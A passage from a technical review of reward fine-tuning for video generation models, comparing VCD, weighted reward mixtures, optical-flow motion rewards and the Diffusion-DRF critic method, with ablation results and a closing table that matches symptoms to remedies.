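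Fifteen people also compared pairs of clips, with 90 clips per model. On the main dataset, they judged VCD more faithful to the picture than untouched Open-Sora in 32.9% of comparisons and less faithful in 9.1%, with ties in the rest. On Japanese ukiyo-e prints, an unusual domain for a video model, V-JEPA beat untouched Open-Sora in 2.9% of comparisons and lost in 28.0%, but VCD won 26.2% and lost 2.9%. Most judgements of how natural the motion looked were ties.

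The distance needs both its amplitude and phase parts. Training on amplitudes alone gave the best match with the picture but lowered the flickering score from 98.98 to 97.76, which means the average pixel change between neighbouring frames rose from 1.02% to 2.24% of the brightness range. Training on phases alone gave the best flickering score, 99.40, but a worse match with the picture than the base model.

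Aoshima and colleagues used VCD as the whole reward. A trainer who wants to keep an image scorer could subtract a weighted VCD from the per-frame reward, though they did not test this. Text-to-video has no user-supplied image, so the first generated frame would have to serve as the reference, with its gradient switched off so that training doesn't alter it to match the other frames. VCD never compares neighbouring frames directly, so the warping error is still worth tracking. The video-text model that T2V-Turbo added to its reward is another possible term, though on its own it removed much of the motion from the VideoCrafter2 student's videos.

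### Giving the image scorer a small share

Choi and colleagues kept an image scorer in their final reward for Wan2.1 but gave it little weight:

| Component | Weight | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign, text alignment | 1.5 | Match between clip and prompt |
| VideoAlign, motion quality | 1.0 | Quality of the movement |
| Dynamic tracking | 0.7 | Speed of the fastest pixels, up to a limit |
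| HPSv3, general form | 0.1 | Appearance of the frames |
| HPSv3, percentile form | 0.1 | Appearance of the frames |

The two forms of HPSv3 are presumably those that Meituan used, one with a fixed prompt and one that counts only the best-scoring frames.

The weights add up to 3.4, so HPSv3 has a nominal share of 6%, but its real influence depends on how widely its scores spread. Between the base model and the tuned one, HPSv3 rose from 1.85 to 10.90 and motion quality from 0.35 to 1.86. After weighting, the rise in motion quality adds 1.5 points, while the rise in HPSv3 adds 0.9 for each of its two forms, or 1.8 in total if both rose by the same amount. If the team added up raw scores, HPSv3 therefore influenced training about as much as motion quality did. If the team first put each score on a common scale, HPSv3's influence was closer to 6%. The team's description of centring and scaling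 the rewards fits either procedure, so copying these weights without checking the scales could give a very different mixture.

Dynamic tracking uses the RAFT optical-flow network on eight pairs of neighbouring frames, spread over a 53-frame clip. For each pair, it takes the average speed $m$ of the fastest 5% of pixels and computes

$$\min(m/\tau,\,1)$$

At the training resolution of 480 by 832 pixels, $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels per frame. The cap removes the incentive to keep speeding up, but the reward, like dynamic degree, still counts shaking as movement. The reward for SkyReels subtracts each frame pair's median flow, then gives a score that rises from 0 at 3 pixels to 1 at 5 pixels and falls back to 0 at 8. A clip at 4 or 6.5 pixels gets 0.5, and a clip at 9 gets 0.

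The ablation leaves HPSv3's own contribution unclear. It compares VideoAlign's three scores, a second mixture that replaces the visual-quality score with HPSv3, and a third that adds dynamic tracking to the second. Only the third kept the clips moving. No run combines VideoAlign and dynamic tracking without HPSv3, so the ablation doesn't show whether HPSv3 still adds anything useful once another term rewards movement.

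The extra scorers add work to every step, but generating clips and updating the model already takes a lot of compute. The full Wan2.1 run took about 525 GPU-hours. Using the mixture also means choosing more weights.

### Replacing the image scorer

VideoAlign is a vision-language model, a network that takes images or video together with text, fine-tuned on people's choices between generated clips. It scores prompt match, visual quality and motion quality separately, so a trainer can weight or drop each score. VisionReward, by Xu and colleagues, uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to answer a series of questions about the clip. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers, with the weights fitted to human preferences. If the reward climbs suspiciously fast, the trainer can check which answers changed.

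Scoring the whole clip has not been enough to preserve movement. When Choi and colleagues used VideoAlign alone, their clips came out almost motionless, even though one of its three scores rates motion quality. A clip with hardly any movement contains little bad movement to penalise.

As a control, *Diffusion-DRF* fine-tuned the same base model on about 5,000 real clips with no reward and a matched number of updates. That model scored 53.42 on VBench-2.0 and the VideoAlign model scored 53.55, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs of *Diffusion-DRF*'s own method. Someone who already has good captioned clips might try ordinary fine-tuning before building a reward.

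*Diffusion-DRF* replaces the trained reward model with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an off-the-shelf vision-language model whose weights stay frozen. This model, the critic, works with captioned real clips:

1. A language model breaks each caption into elements such as objects, movements and colours. From these it writes yes-or-no questions about the match with the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality.
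2. The critic answers the questions in advance and adds a short explanation to each answer. For physics and visual quality, its answers concern the real clip. The team stores the answers and explanations.
3. The video model generates a clip from the caption. The critic receives ten of its 49 frames with each question, plus ten frames of the real clip for the questions about physics and visual quality.
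4. The loss measures how improbable the stored answer and explanation are, according to the critic, given the generated clip.

Written out, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p\big(y_i^{(t)}\mid \text{clip(s)},\,q_i,\,y_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $y_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th token of its stored answer and explanation, and $M$ is the total number of tokens. Every token contributes to the gradient, which runs back through the critic, the decoder and the last four denoising steps. If the stored explanation mentions a brown turtle shell and the generated shell is green, the critic gives the word "brown" a lower probability, and the gradient from that token pushes the shell's colour back towards brown.

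To check whether this gradient reaches the right places, the team inserted blur, noise or a short freeze into parts of 200 clips. The damaged parts made up about 10% of the video and received 25% of the gradient, compared with about 13% with yes-or-no answers alone.

*Diffusion-DRF* raised the VBench-2.0 score of Wan2.1-1.3B from 52.99 to 55.38 and that of CogVideoX from 49.52 to 51.89. Diversity on Wan2.1 rose from 58.6 to 64.4, whereas tuning with PickScore had halved it. Sixteen people compared 600 pairs of clips and preferred the tuned model in 29% of judgements and the base model in 17%, with ties in the rest. They judged only how well each clip followed its prompt, not flicker or the amount of movement.

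The ablations show how much of the gain depends on having every part in place:

| Reward on Wan2.1 | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.99 |
| Prompt-match questions only | 52.15 |
| Visual-quality questions only | 52.45 |
| Physics questions only | 51.81 |
| Prompt match and visual quality | 53.92 |
| All questions, no explanations | 53.30 |
| All questions, explanations from other clips | 52.47 |
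| All questions, no real clips for comparison | 53.15 |
| Full method | 55.38 |

Using only visual-quality questions, which come closest to what an image scorer measures, left the model slightly worse than before. Without real clips for comparison, the score was within normal variation of the base model's. The same happened when the team paired each caption with an unrelated real clip, so the method needs a matching real clip for every training prompt. With a smaller critic of about one billion parameters, the method reached only 53.10.

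For this critic on video, training more denoising steps also helped. Training only the last step, as InstructVideo and VADER do, gave 53.16, barely above the base model. Two steps gave 54.36, three gave 55.05 and four gave 55.38, while peak memory per GPU rose from 56 to 75 GB. Clark and colleagues found that fewer steps worked better on images, but they compared much longer stretches of the sampler.

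The critic still samples time coarsely. The tuned model scored below the base model when the critic received two to six frames, and clearly above it only with eight or more. Even ten evenly spaced frames from a 49-frame clip are about five frames apart, so the critic never receives two neighbouring frames and can miss rapid flicker, which the visual-quality question lists as a defect. Training also takes longer than with VideoAlign. Each step takes about the same time, but the best checkpoint comes at step 1,500 instead of 500, which requires 158 GPU-hours instead of 50. This model, too, collapses beyond about 3,000 steps.

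Anyone reproducing the method should also check what "Yes" means. In the published question templates for physics and visual quality, "Yes" means the clip has a defect, but the team writes that it kept only samples whose reference answers were all "Yes". If both were literally true, the loss would reward defects.

The table below matches the main symptoms to the option with the most relevant evidence.

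| Symptom | Option to try | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quality falls late in training | An earlier checkpoint, or a scaled-down LoRA if only the final adapter exists | There may be no checkpoint better than the base model |
| Clips follow the prompt less well | A penalty on distance from the base model sampled with guidance | The measured gain is small and comes from a mixed reward |
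| Image-to-video clips drift away from the user's picture | VCD | Less movement |
| Clips become still | A capped reward for optical flow and a smaller share for the image scorer | Shaking counts as movement |
| All clips take on one style | Questions about prompt match, physics and visual quality, as in *Diffusion-DRF* | Needs matching real clips and more GPU time, and still collapses in long runs |
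| Colours flicker between neighbouring frames | VCD in image-to-video; fewer rewarded frames in text-to-video | VCD compares frames only with the first, and the evidence for rewarding fewer frames is mostly visual |
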